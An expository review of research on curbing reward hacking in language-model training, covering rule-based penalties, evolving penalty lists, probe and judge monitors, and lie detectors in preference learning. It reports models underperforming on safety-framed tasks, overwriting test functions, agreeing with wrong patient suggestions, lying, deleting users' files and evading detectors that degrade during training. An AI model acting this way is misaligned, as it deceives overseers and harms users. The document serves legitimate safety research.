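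OpenAI measured the problem with pairs of coding tasks. The two tasks in each pair had the same technical content, but their names, comments and documentation presented one as safety research and the other as research on improving AI capabilities. Astra completed about 10 per cent of the graded items in the safety version and 16 per cent in the capabilities version. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

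The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* (2026), reports how the gap changed as OpenAI removed runs with visible warning signs:

| Runs removed | Remaining gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Open refusals | 5 |
| Also those whose reasoning stated a decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also those whose reasoning expressed even brief ethical doubt | 0.75 |

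A detector that recognised every stated decision to withhold help would thus have accounted for only about 0.3 of the 6 points. Ethical doubt looks like a much better warning sign, but the table doesn't prove that doubt caused the poor work, since the tasks that raised doubts may also have been harder. Penalising doubt would be a bad idea in any case, because OpenAI wants a model with an ethical objection to state it openly, and a penalty could teach the model to leave the doubt out of its reasoning and still do the work badly.

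The gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning. According to IT之家, OpenAI found that one of its graders, in certain tests, scored quietly withholding help above both refusing openly and doing the whole task. If training with that grader caused Astra to underperform, the underperformance was a form of reward hacking, and correcting the grader might have prevented it. But OpenAI couldn't establish that the grader was the cause. Reversing the changes that one set of supervised training examples had made to the model removed the gap, but further experiments did not show that those examples alone explained the gap.

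OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically trying to hide its abilities or obstruct safety research, though it couldn't rule out motives that didn't appear in the model's written reasoning. Its simplest hypothesis is that Astra was too cautious. Many of the tasks involved things a model learns to avoid, such as helping another model evade a monitor, and an instruction to be careful widened the gap by half. If that hypothesis is right, heavier penalties for anything resembling misconduct could make this problem worse, unless the training also rewards the model for saying openly what it won't do.

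## Penalising specific bad actions of language-model agents

Developers can list particular bad actions, such as deleting a folder without checking its contents, and penalise only those, because penalising everything that resembles misconduct can make a model too cautious. Li and Shi (2026) developed this approach in *RLVP* for language models that act on people's behalf, for example by phoning a bank to settle a billing dispute. Such an agent might settle the dispute by skipping the bank's authentication steps or by phoning somebody who has asked not to be called. Rewarding only the result can't discourage these violations, and it encourages them whenever they settle disputes faster.

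### A rule engine that checks each action

In RLVP, a program called a rule engine checks every action. The result depends only on the action and the situation just before it, so the same case always gets the same result. The rule engine penalises actions that break a rule and credits actions that carry out a required step. Training applies each penalty or credit only to the tokens of the action responsible, so the good steps around a bad one aren't penalised for it.

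Li and Shi use penalties because software can usually detect a bad action more easily than it can detect progress. It can check whether an agent phoned someone at midnight, but not whether the call brought the dispute closer to a settlement. Even a measurable form of progress may be useless early on. For software repair, they tried measuring progress by the share of hidden tests each attempt passed, but all 156 attempts by a 30-billion-parameter model scored zero.

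### Learning when every attempt fails

With a pass-or-fail reward, group-based training learns nothing when every attempt at a task fails, or when every attempt succeeds, because the rewards are then all equal. Let O be the outcome reward, Φ the score for the agent's actions along the way, and w the weight of that score. Within a group, the variance of the total reward is

$$\text{Var}(O + w\Phi) = \text{Var}(O) + w^2\,\text{Var}(\Phi) + 2w\,\text{Cov}(O, \Phi)$$

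If every attempt fails, the first and last terms are zero. Any learning then has to come from differences in Φ.

Suppose four attempts at one bug fix all fail the hidden test. A destructive command subtracts 1 from an attempt's score and, in the last column, running the tests also adds 0.5. The figures are each attempt's advantage, which is its score relative to the group.

| Attempt | Outcome only | With the penalty | With the penalty and the credit |
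|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up at once | 0 | +0.58 | +0.23 |
| Edits the wrong function | 0 | +0.58 | +0.23 |
| Runs the tests, then edits the wrong function | 0 | +0.58 | +1.15 |
| Deletes the project folder | 0 | −1.73 | −1.61 |

The penalty alone teaches the model not to delete the folder, but giving up then scores as well as running the tests. The credit makes running the tests score higher.

When some attempts succeed, the covariance term can cancel a penalty. If two attempts succeed by running a destructive command and two fail without running it, a reward of 1 for success and a penalty of 1 for the command give all four a total reward of zero.

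Li and Shi tested the argument on real software bugs that were too hard for their 8-billion-parameter model. They penalised rerunning a failed command and editing without testing, and gave credit for running tests and making edits. With only the outcome reward, the agent took about 1.5 productive actions per episode throughout training. With the penalties and credits, it reached 6.5 in one run and 11.4 in another, partly because the credits directly rewarded those actions. The penalised actions also became rarer, but the agent still fixed essentially no bugs.

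### Why the two scores are normalised separately

RLVP normalises the outcome and path scores separately before combining them. Suppose two of four attempts succeed, and one of the successful ones also runs a destructive command with a penalty of 0.1. If the trainer subtracts the penalty first and then normalises, that attempt has an advantage of +0.89, compared with +1.10 for the clean success, so training would make both more likely. If the trainer instead normalises each score separately within the group and weights them equally, the destructive attempt gets +1 for its outcome and −1.73 for its path, a total of −0.73.

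*GDPO* (2026) found a related problem with adding rewards together before normalising them. Two answers with total rewards of 0 and 1 receive the same advantages as two answers with 0 and 2, so an answer that meets one requirement can get the same advantage as one that meets both. *GDPO* also normalises each reward separately to fix this. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) examines the same choice for caps on costs, enforced by a penalty with an adjustable multiplier. If the trainer combines rewards and costs before normalising, raising the multiplier also raises the standard deviation that divides them, so the penalty doesn't grow in proportion to the multiplier.

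Separate normalisation cancels the size of the penalty, so a designer who considers deleting a database worse than making an unnecessary phone call has to apply weights afterwards to reflect that.

### Fewer destructive commands

Li and Shi first used simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks with rules such as reading a file before changing it and not repeating a request that somebody has just refused. Agents trained with only an outcome reward solved the tasks but broke rules in nearly every episode. With the full method, violations fell to near zero and task success stayed high in models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

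They then used TerminalBench, where an agent runs real shell commands in an isolated container. The table gives averages over five training runs of each kind with a 4-billion-parameter model.

| | Outcome reward only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Task success | 0.122 | 0.097 |
| Productive actions per episode | About 4 | About 13 |

The penalty reduced violations by a factor of nearly six without making the agent do less. With the penalty, the agent committed about one violation for every 20 productive actions, compared with almost one for every productive action without it.

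The two success rates do not differ significantly, but with so few runs, this is weak evidence that the penalty does not harm performance. The true difference could plausibly be anything from a loss of 0.13, which would reduce the success rate to zero, to a gain of 0.08. Li and Shi acknowledge that they still need to test a more capable model.

Li works for Pine AI, whose assistant makes phone calls for users, but all of these tasks are stand-ins for live deployment. Li and Shi expect the mechanism to work on live calls, but they don't expect the same numerical results.

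### Four design rules and the inaction trap

Li and Shi give four rules for designing such penalties:

1. Penalise a specific action, not a lack of progress. An agent can avoid every unproductive step by taking no steps at all. The support for this rule is mostly argument, although a small cost on every step did hurt training in one set of file-editing tasks.
2. Keep the outcome reward. If the penalty is the only signal, an agent can achieve a perfect score by doing nothing, which Li and Shi call the *inaction trap*. They trained a model to prove theorems with a penalty for each failed proof step and no other reward. Its success rate collapsed to essentially zero in all three runs, while three reward signals without a penalty kept working in every run.
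3. Give credit for the compliant action. When Li and Shi added a credit to the theorem-proving penalty, one run reached full success and two still collapsed. In the simulated administration and service tasks, versions without the credit or without example demonstrations did not reliably produce agents that both succeeded and followed the rules.
4. Make sure the agent will try the compliant action, and check it in a way the agent can't fool. In one test, the agent had to read an access file and request permission before writing to a protected file. It never did so, even with the rule in its prompt, so there was nothing for the credit to reinforce. A single demonstration raised success on new tasks to 100 per cent.

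The theorem-proving test is a particularly harsh case for the second rule, because almost any attempt at a proof risks a failed step. An agent can, however, work productively without ever deleting a database, so penalising only deletion might leave the rest of its behaviour unchanged.

For the fourth rule, Li and Shi also replaced the rule engine with the model's own judgement of whether it had broken a rule. This judgement detected every violation, and only about 6 per cent of the violations it flagged were wrong. Training with it as the penalty still left 0.94 violations per episode, compared with 0.38 for the rule engine. With the rule engine, task success averaged 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.47. One run at 100 per cent and two at zero would produce these figures, yet Li and Shi call the rule engine decisive in every run.

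Penalties for breaking checkable rules can still make an agent avoid actions it needs to take. In a simulated airline service desk, a general rule to confirm before acting led the agent to stop taking the risky actions that customers needed. Rules drawn from the airline's own policy prevented this, but the average reward rose only from 0.10 to 0.35, compared with 0.09 to 0.50 for the outcome reward alone. Li and Shi recommend penalties for constraints that don't affect success, but the confirmation rule was unrelated to success and still caused the problem. The agent may also need an easy way to comply with the rule and still finish the task.

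### File deletions outside the laboratory

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) warns that an instruction as simple as "clean the folder" can lead a coding agent to run a command that permanently deletes data. During training, a simulated user made edits that conflicted with the model's work, and the model earned a reward if it did not undo them. This reward is closer to Li and Shi's credit for compliance than to a penalty.

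A later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6, nevertheless deleted some users' files. The HOME variable normally points to the user's home directory. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model typically tried to point HOME to a temporary directory instead, then deleted the home directory by mistake. *Incident 1671* in the AI Incident Database describes an investor who lost most of the files in their home directory this way during a cleanup.

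A rule against deleting whole folders would have flagged that command, but it would also flag every legitimate cleanup. A better rule would check where the variable points, but somebody has to think of each such check. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports a case in which a Claude Code agent cleaned out a test copy containing 614 special Windows folders that linked to live files. The agent followed the links and deleted about 48,000 files that it should have kept. A rule that allowed deletions inside the test copy would have missed this unless its designer had thought of links.

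### Penalties that change during training

Other faults are hard to list in advance because they appear only as training proceeds. They are common when the reward comes from a *preference reward model*, a network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, introduced a method called Dynalize, which revises the list of penalties during training:

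1. Every five training steps, a large language model, the proposer, reads 32 recent answers, two for each of 16 prompts. It also receives their reward-model scores and the current penalties. It looks for faults in the answers that the reward model favours.
2. A proposed penalty is eligible only if the proposer finds the fault in answers to at least two prompts. A second check discards it if an existing penalty already covers the same fault. Each round adds at most one penalty.
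3. A smaller model, the judge, checks every training answer against the list. Each match subtracts 0.5 from the reward.
4. A penalty leaves the list when no answer in a step's sample triggers it. The proposer can bring it back later, as happened with a penalty for overlong stories.

The version of group-based training they used subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the size of the penalty still matters.

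Baldo and colleagues trained one model to write replies as a counsellor and another to write short stories. They tested both on separate benchmarks. The table shows the scores at the best point in training and averaged over the last 50 of 200 steps.

| | Reward model only, best → end | Dynalize, best → end |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling (scale of 1 to 6) | 3.69 → 3.39 | 3.92 → 3.84 |
| Creative writing (scale of 0 to 100) | 58.9 → 56.0 | 62.1 → 60.8 |

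Without the penalties, the reward model's scores kept rising while the benchmark scores fell, a clear sign of reward hacking. With them, the final reward-model scores were lower but the benchmark scores were higher. The proposer also served as the benchmark's judge, so Baldo and colleagues had two other models grade the same counselling conversations. Dynalize's advantage was similar or larger with both. However, the counselling comparison used only one training run of each kind.

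The training produced 20 penalties for counselling and 15 for stories. Typical faults were asking a patient several questions at once and having a villain change sides after one short speech. On 1,000 new counselling conversations, over 90 per cent of replies from the model trained without penalties had at least one of the listed faults. Its replies averaged more than four faults each, compared with fewer than two under Dynalize. Without penalties, the share of replies opening with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60 per cent. It rose in the same way under Dynalize until a penalty covered that opening. Without penalties, almost every story on new prompts came to contain the word "galactic".

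These counts show that the penalised habits became rarer, and the benchmark gives some evidence that the replies improved. About half of the counselling gain came from one of the five criteria, natural and unrepetitive language, which overlaps heavily with the penalties. Scores on the other four rose by 0.19 to 0.35 points.

### What a fixed list and a revised list miss

A fixed list applies from the first training step and can cover an action the agent has never tried. But it misses faults that nobody foresaw, and correcting known faults can expose new ones. Baldo and colleagues retrained their counselling reward model with about 15,000 extra comparisons that favoured replies without the listed faults. The policy still learned to exploit the reward model, mostly in new ways. Many of the original penalties were for long-winded replies, but one of the new ones was for replies of only a word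 or two.

A revised list can catch such changes, but only after a fault has become fairly common, so it suits habits that spread gradually. Suppose an agent destroys a user's files in one attempt in 1,000. In a training run of this size, that would happen about 100 times, but there would be only about a 2 per cent chance that any of the proposer's samples included it for two different prompts. Rare, irreversible actions therefore need a rule written in advance.

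The two methods also differ in who or what decides what counts as a violation. Li and Shi wrote most of their rules by hand. In one set of tasks, they replaced the handwritten rules with three general rules based on labels for each tool, such as whether it reads or changes data, and training was almost as efficient. This saves work, but whoever labels the tools then partly decides what counts as a violation.

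In the counselling experiment, the reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' preferences, but language models proposed the penalties, applied them and scored the benchmark. Baldo and colleagues told the model proposing penalties to return an empty list rather than penalise genuine quality, but it still added penalties for reassuring patients that an exercise won't be a burden and for explaining at length why a technique works. The reward model may have rewarded these habits too much, or the psychologists may have valued them. The higher benchmark scores support the list as a whole, but clinicians would have to review each penalty to find out which ones discourage good counselling.

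## Penalties triggered by learned detectors in language-model training

A learned detector can flag cheating that nobody wrote a rule for, but one that is accurate when the language model starts training may be much less accurate by the end. Recent experiments have measured how often this happens and tested which designs make it less likely.

### Three tasks with known loopholes

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, on three tasks that each had a loophole. They didn't ask the model to cheat or teach it how beforehand. They trained it with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) and ran every experiment ten times, with the training data in a different order each time.

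| Task | Reward | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Solving programming problems | 3 for passing the tests, plus 0.5 for code that compiles | Replacing the function that runs the tests |
| Answering patients' questions | 1 for agreeing with a doctor's answer; 0.5 for a wrong answer that agrees with the patient's own suggestion | Agreeing with a wrong suggestion |
| Writing short biographies | Points for accuracy, quality and number of facts, with double weight on the number of facts | Adding many false facts |

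In the programming task, a run counted as cheating if cheating answers came to outnumber correct ones, or if the share of correct answers fell below half its starting level. Without a detector, all ten runs ended in cheating.

The researchers then added either a probe or a judge. The probe read Qwen3-4B's internal activity and was trained on separate datasets, such as examples of deceptive text. The judge was a much larger model, Qwen3 235B, which read each answer along with a general description of reward hacking that did not mention the loophole. In the programming task, each time the detector flagged an answer, the reward fell by 3, the same amount the model earned for passing the tests.

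Most runs still ended in cheating. With the loophole removed, models trained against the judge solved only slightly more problems than before training, and models trained against the probe solved slightly fewer. Models that had trained without a loophole did much better.

### When cheating stops paying

Wong and colleagues compare the payoffs under a detector that is right 90 per cent of the time. A cheating answer earns 3.5, minus a penalty of 3 in nine cases out of ten:

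$$3.5 - 3 \times 0.9 = 0.8$$

Around the time cheating took off, the model could solve about 35 per cent of the problems honestly. The detector wrongly flags one honest attempt in ten, so an honest attempt earns about

$$0.5 + 3 \times 0.35 - 3 \times 0.1 = 1.25$$

Honest effort therefore has the higher payoff. If the detector makes both kinds of error equally often, the two payoffs are equal, at about 1.03 each, when its accuracy is 82.5 per cent.

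Real detectors rarely make both errors equally often. Let T be the share of cheating answers that the detector flags, F the share of honest answers it flags, s the share of problems the model can solve honestly, and w the size of the penalty as a multiple of the reward for passing. On the same payoffs, cheating earns less than honest effort if

$$w\,(T - F) > 1 - s$$

When w is 1 and s is 0.35, T must exceed F by more than 65 percentage points. The table gives each detector's error rates before training. The researchers simulated the last two detectors by flipping 10 or 30 per cent of the correct labels at random.

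| Detector | Accuracy | Cheating flagged (T) | Honest answers flagged (F) | T − F, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 76% | 51% | 9.6% | 41 |
| Judge (Qwen3 235B) | 86% | 67% | 3.5% | 64 |
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 90% | 10% | 80 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 70% | 30% | 40 |

The probe falls well short of 65 points and the judge just misses it, so cheating earned more reward than honest effort under both from the start. It also did under the 70 per cent detector, earning 1.4 compared with 0.65 for honest effort. Yet that detector matched or beat both the probe and the judge at suppressing cheating and at preserving the model's ability to solve problems, although these figures suggest it should have done about as well as the probe and much worse than the judge.

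### Random errors and systematic errors

The likely reason is that a model can't learn to exploit random errors. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of cheating, and a detector always catches nine of them and never catches the tenth, so it flags 90 per cent of cheating at first. The tenth kind earns the full reward of 3.5 every time, so training makes it more common, and the share of cheating the detector flags falls towards zero. If the detector instead missed one cheating answer in ten at random, every kind would earn 0.8 on average, so the detector would keep flagging 90 per cent.

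The real detectors got worse during training. In the first three runs with the Qwen3 judge, its accuracy fell by 43 per cent. Three other judges not used in training lost 30 to 34 per cent of their accuracy on the same runs, so the judges seem to share some weaknesses.

The judges' accuracy before training poorly predicted which would do best. GLM 5.1, a larger model, had almost the same error rates as Qwen3 235B on the benchmark, but models trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4 per cent of the test problems, compared with 12.7 per cent for those trained against Qwen3 235B. Letting the judge reason before scoring helped Qwen3 but made GLM 5.1 worse.

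Wong and colleagues also trained a probe on cheating from three earlier runs without a detector. This probe suppressed cheating in repeats of those three runs and in seven new runs. In the new runs, however, training lowered the probe's scores for the same text by about as much as it had with the original probe, so the model was becoming harder to monitor even where it wasn't cheating.

All of these detectors stayed fixed during training. Updating them as the model changes, as Baldo and colleagues do with their list of penalties, might keep them accurate for longer, but Wong and colleagues did not test this.

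### Graded penalties, thresholds and screening

A trainer can use a detector's score in several ways. A graded penalty is proportional to the score, so almost every answer loses some reward. A threshold penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward of answers that score above a cut-off. Screening leaves flagged answers out of the update, so of these methods it gives the model the least information about what the detector recognises.

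Wong and colleagues found a trade-off between these designs. They measured the size of the penalties relative to the other rewards during the first 20 training steps. When the penalties were relatively large, fewer runs ended in cheating (a correlation of −0.65), but the probe lost more of its sensitivity (a much weaker correlation of −0.24).

When graded penalties were weighted heavily, at up to twice the reward for passing, 40 per cent of runs collapsed and the model produced only wrong answers. In a group where the detector flagged most of the answers, a useless but unflagged answer had the highest reward, so training favoured useless answers. This resembles the inaction trap that Li and Shi found with rule-based penalties.

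Screening fully preserved the probe's sensitivity, but in some runs the model still learned to cheat in ways the probe had missed from the start. Screening with a judge brought no benefit.

Even screening with perfect labels failed in four of ten runs. The labels counted an answer as cheating only if it successfully replaced the test function and didn't solve the problem. Training therefore kept answers that replaced the test function but also solved the problem, and made them more common. Nothing in the training discouraged replacing the function, so the model went on to do it without solving the problem. A penalty with the same labels would at least have made successful cheating less likely.

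Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem when training detectors in *HACKTRACE*. A detector that learns only from successful cheating may treat an agent as honest when it tampers with its tests and still fails. They tested detectors that read a model's internal activity on problems where the agent could edit the tests. Detectors trained only on successful cheating scored an attempt to cheat higher than an honest answer to the same problem 13 to 65 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Detectors trained on all attempts did so at least 96 per cent of the time.

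### How heavy the penalty should be

In Wong and colleagues' programming task, penalties worth half the reward for passing did not reduce cheating, because a caught cheat still earned 3.5 − 1.5 = 2, while an honest attempt earned 1.55 on average. Cheating would therefore have earned more even with a perfect detector. Doubling the penalty weight from 1 to 2 lowers the required gap between T and F from 65 points to about 33. The probe's 41-point gap would then be enough, as long as its accuracy held.

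Jiang and colleagues found an even clearer effect of the penalty's weight. They trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems, with a reward of 1 for passing the visible tests. They subtracted the detector's score, between 0 and 1, multiplied by a weight, from this reward. The table shows results from one of their training set-ups, with 16 runs for each weight.

| Weight | Reward for a cheating answer with a score of 1 | Cheating, as a share of passing answers | Honest passing answers, as a share of attempts |
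|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1 | 82% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 81% | 10% |
| 1 | 0 | 30% | 23% |
| 10 | −9 | 3% | 27% |

An honest failure earns 0 and should have a low detector score. At a penalty weight of 0.5, a caught cheat therefore still gets a higher reward after the penalty than an honest failure, and at a weight of 1 the two are roughly equal. The weight must be above 1 for a caught cheat to do clearly worse. In another set-up, a weight of 2 was enough to reduce cheating to between 2 and 3 per cent.

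The strong penalties also raised the share of all attempts that were honest and passed a hidden set of tests, from 3–6 per cent without a penalty to 16–17 per cent. Cheating stayed near zero when the researchers extended training at a penalty weight of 10.

Several differences may explain why this penalty succeeded where Wong and colleagues' probe mostly failed. Jiang and colleagues trained their detectors on many thousands of labelled attempts by the same model at the same kind of problem, while the probe was trained on unrelated text. Jiang and colleagues' heaviest penalties were also much larger relative to the reward. Their prompt told the agent to make the tests pass by any means necessary, so it had less reason to disguise its cheating than a model that has learned that cheating is forbidden.

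An accurate detector and a heavy penalty did not always prevent cheating. Jiang and colleagues also tried a simple detector that used only the words in the answer. At first, it scored cheating answers above honest ones 96 per cent of the time. After 240 steps of training against it with a penalty weight of 10, that figure had fallen to 14 per cent, and 46 per cent of the passing answers in training were cheating again.

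### Easier tasks

Whether cheating earns more reward than honest attempts also depends on the share of problems a model can solve honestly. Wong and colleagues compared three sets of programming problems, of which the model could initially solve 20, 38 and 49 per cent. At these rates, and with a penalty equal to the reward for passing, honest attempts would earn more than cheating only if the gap between T and F exceeded 80 points on the hardest set or 51 on the easiest.

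Easier problems reduced cheating even without a detector. On the easiest set, 60 per cent of runs ended in cheating, compared with 100 per cent on the hardest, and cheating began about 70 steps later on average. Cheating still had the higher expected reward on every set, so expected reward alone doesn't explain the difference. Group-based training probably explains it, because a cheating answer scores no better than the rest of its group when most of them pass honestly.

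The easier problems might only have delayed the cheating, so the researchers extended these runs from 400 to 800 steps. The rate of cheating hardly changed.

### Improved designs

Wong and colleagues then applied what they had learned to the other two tasks. They lowered the detectors' thresholds to catch more cheating, replaced some hard examples with easier ones, and used a more capable judge. They also switched from penalties to screening when using the probes.

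| Task and detector | Basic penalty | Improved design: change in cheating compared with no detector |
|---|---|---|
| Patients' questions, judge | Some reduction | −23.2 points |
| Patients' questions, probe | No reduction | −22.4 points |
| Biographies, judge | No reduction | −86.2 points |
| Biographies, probe | No reduction | −9 points |

On the patients' questions, both improved designs reduced cheating to the level of a model trained without the loophole. The judge did not reduce the model's medical accuracy, while the probe reduced it by 1.2 points. But the lower threshold made the probe indiscriminate. On a benchmark, it flagged 75 per cent of cheating answers and 48 per cent of honest ones, so screening with it discards a lot of honest work.

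The biography probe still largely failed. It flagged 68 per cent of cheating biographies in a benchmark but only about 30 per cent of those that emerged during training. Easier examples and screening made its results slightly worse, so these changes don't help in every case.

The judge also looks less successful with biographies when accuracy is measured directly. Wong and colleagues counted a biography as cheating if its score for detail was above 0.7 and a reference text supported fewer than 20 per cent of its claims. The improved judge eliminated such biographies, but the share of supported claims rose only from 11 per cent without a detector to 32 per cent. The model reached 49 per cent when trained without the extra weight on detail.

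All of these results come from one small model and loopholes the researchers already knew about. Wong and colleagues warn that cheating in real training is likely to be more varied and harder to define, and that larger models may behave in more sophisticated ways.

### Lie detectors in preference training

A detector can also affect the reward indirectly, by changing the human judgements a model learns from. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, consider a developer with two kinds of reviewer. Cheap reviewers prefer a pleasing lie if they don't realise it is one. Expensive reviewers check carefully and reject lies, but the developer can't afford to have them read every answer, so it uses a lie detector to choose which ones they see.

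Cundy and Gleave simulated the reviewers with fixed payoffs of 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a caught lie. They used these payoffs to choose between a true and a false answer in each of about 58,500 examples, and trained Llama-3.1-8B on the choices. If the detector catches a share t of lies, a lie is worth on average

$$2(1-t) - t = 2 - 3t$$

This is less than 1, the reward for the truth, whenever t is above one third. If the model didn't adapt to the detector, catching just over a third of lies would be enough for honesty to earn more reward on average than lying.

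In practice, a much higher rate was necessary. With GRPO, detectors that caught fewer than about 70 per cent of lies produced models that lied in more than 85 per cent of their answers. The original model had lied in 22 per cent. These three trained models show the range:

| Training method | Lies caught by the detector in training | Lies in the trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
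| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 82% | 15% |

The most obvious of the three factors that favoured honesty was a detector that caught more lies. Cundy and Gleave recommend that the detector catch more than 90 per cent of lies in the kind of text the model will produce.

Less exploration during training also reduced lying. A model trained with GRPO can learn through exploration which lies the detector misses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses a fixed set of answer pairs that the model didn't write, and models trained this way lied in fewer than 25 per cent of answers at realistic detection rates.

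The third factor was a strong penalty for moving away from an honest reference model, much like the one Laidlaw and colleagues proposed for unfamiliar behaviour. When the detector caught about 70 per cent of lies, training with a weak penalty left around 90 per cent of answers as undetected lies, while a strong penalty brought lying towards zero. The penalty's strength mattered much less when the detector caught about 90 per cent of lies.

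More capable models might be better at exploiting a detector's errors, or their lies might be easier to detect. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, using models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters and keeping each trained model at roughly the same distance from its reference model. With a detector that caught 99 per cent of lies in the training data, undetected lies fell from 34 per cent of answers for the smallest model to 14 per cent for the largest. Part of this improvement arose because the larger reference models were more honest before reinforcement learning began.

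A variant of the method drops the expensive reviewers and gives every flagged answer a payoff of −1, whether or not it is a lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that this worked about as well when the detector caught at least 90 per cent of lies, with undetected lies in roughly 10 to 20 per cent of answers. In Cundy and Gleave's earlier trial, however, lying increased again when the detector was sensitive enough to flag many true answers.

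False alarms became a serious problem when the detector had learned from a different kind of text than it was checking. In one test, Hollinsworth and colleagues applied a detector trained on other models' answers to answers by the 8-billion-parameter model. At high detection rates, it flagged more than half of the true answers. In the version with expensive reviewers, the developer would have to pay for a careful check of each of these false alarms.

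### Evaluating a detector penalty

If a detector raises fewer alarms during training, the model may be cheating less or the detector may be missing more. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) reports training runs that all ended with a median detector score of zero, although the share of cheating answers ranged from about 9 to 94 per cent. Wong and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which penalising a model's visible reasoning also failed to stop the cheating, and made the reasoning less revealing.

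A trainer needs a measure of cheating that is not used in the reward. For programming, this can be a hidden set of tests. For medical answers or biographies, it can be a comparison with reference material or expert review. Testing the model with the loophole removed also helps, because a penalty can stop the cheating but leave the model unable to do the task.

A second detector is a weaker check than an independent measure of behaviour. In Jiang and colleagues' work, a detector based on the model's internal activity flagged 96 per cent of the cheating that their word-based detector no longer caught. But when Wong and colleagues used other language models to check a judge's work, those models had also lost much of their accuracy. A second detector is probably more useful if it relies on a different kind of evidence, though only an independent measure of behaviour can confirm this.

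The trainer should also retest the original detector on a fixed set of known cheating answers, because a detector can give fewer false alarms while also becoming worse at catching cheating. In one of Wong and colleagues' runs, the model never learned to cheat, and the probe's false alarms fell from about 60 per cent of answers to almost none. But the share of cheating answers from earlier runs that it flagged also fell, from 89 to 48 per cent, so it would have missed about half of any cheating that started later.

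Each training run is only one test of a penalty, so a few clean runs leave a lot of doubt. If none of three runs ends in cheating, the true failure rate could still be as high as 63 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Ten clean runs lower that limit to 26 per cent, and it takes 59 to bring the limit below 5 per cent.

Early results can also understate or overstate how well a penalty works. With Jiang and colleagues' detector at a penalty weight of 1, 30 per cent of passing answers still involved cheating during the first 120 steps. In the runs they continued, cheating had disappeared by steps 260 to 360. With a rival detector at the same weight, cheating rose from 39 per cent of passing answers in the early period to 51 per cent in the later one.
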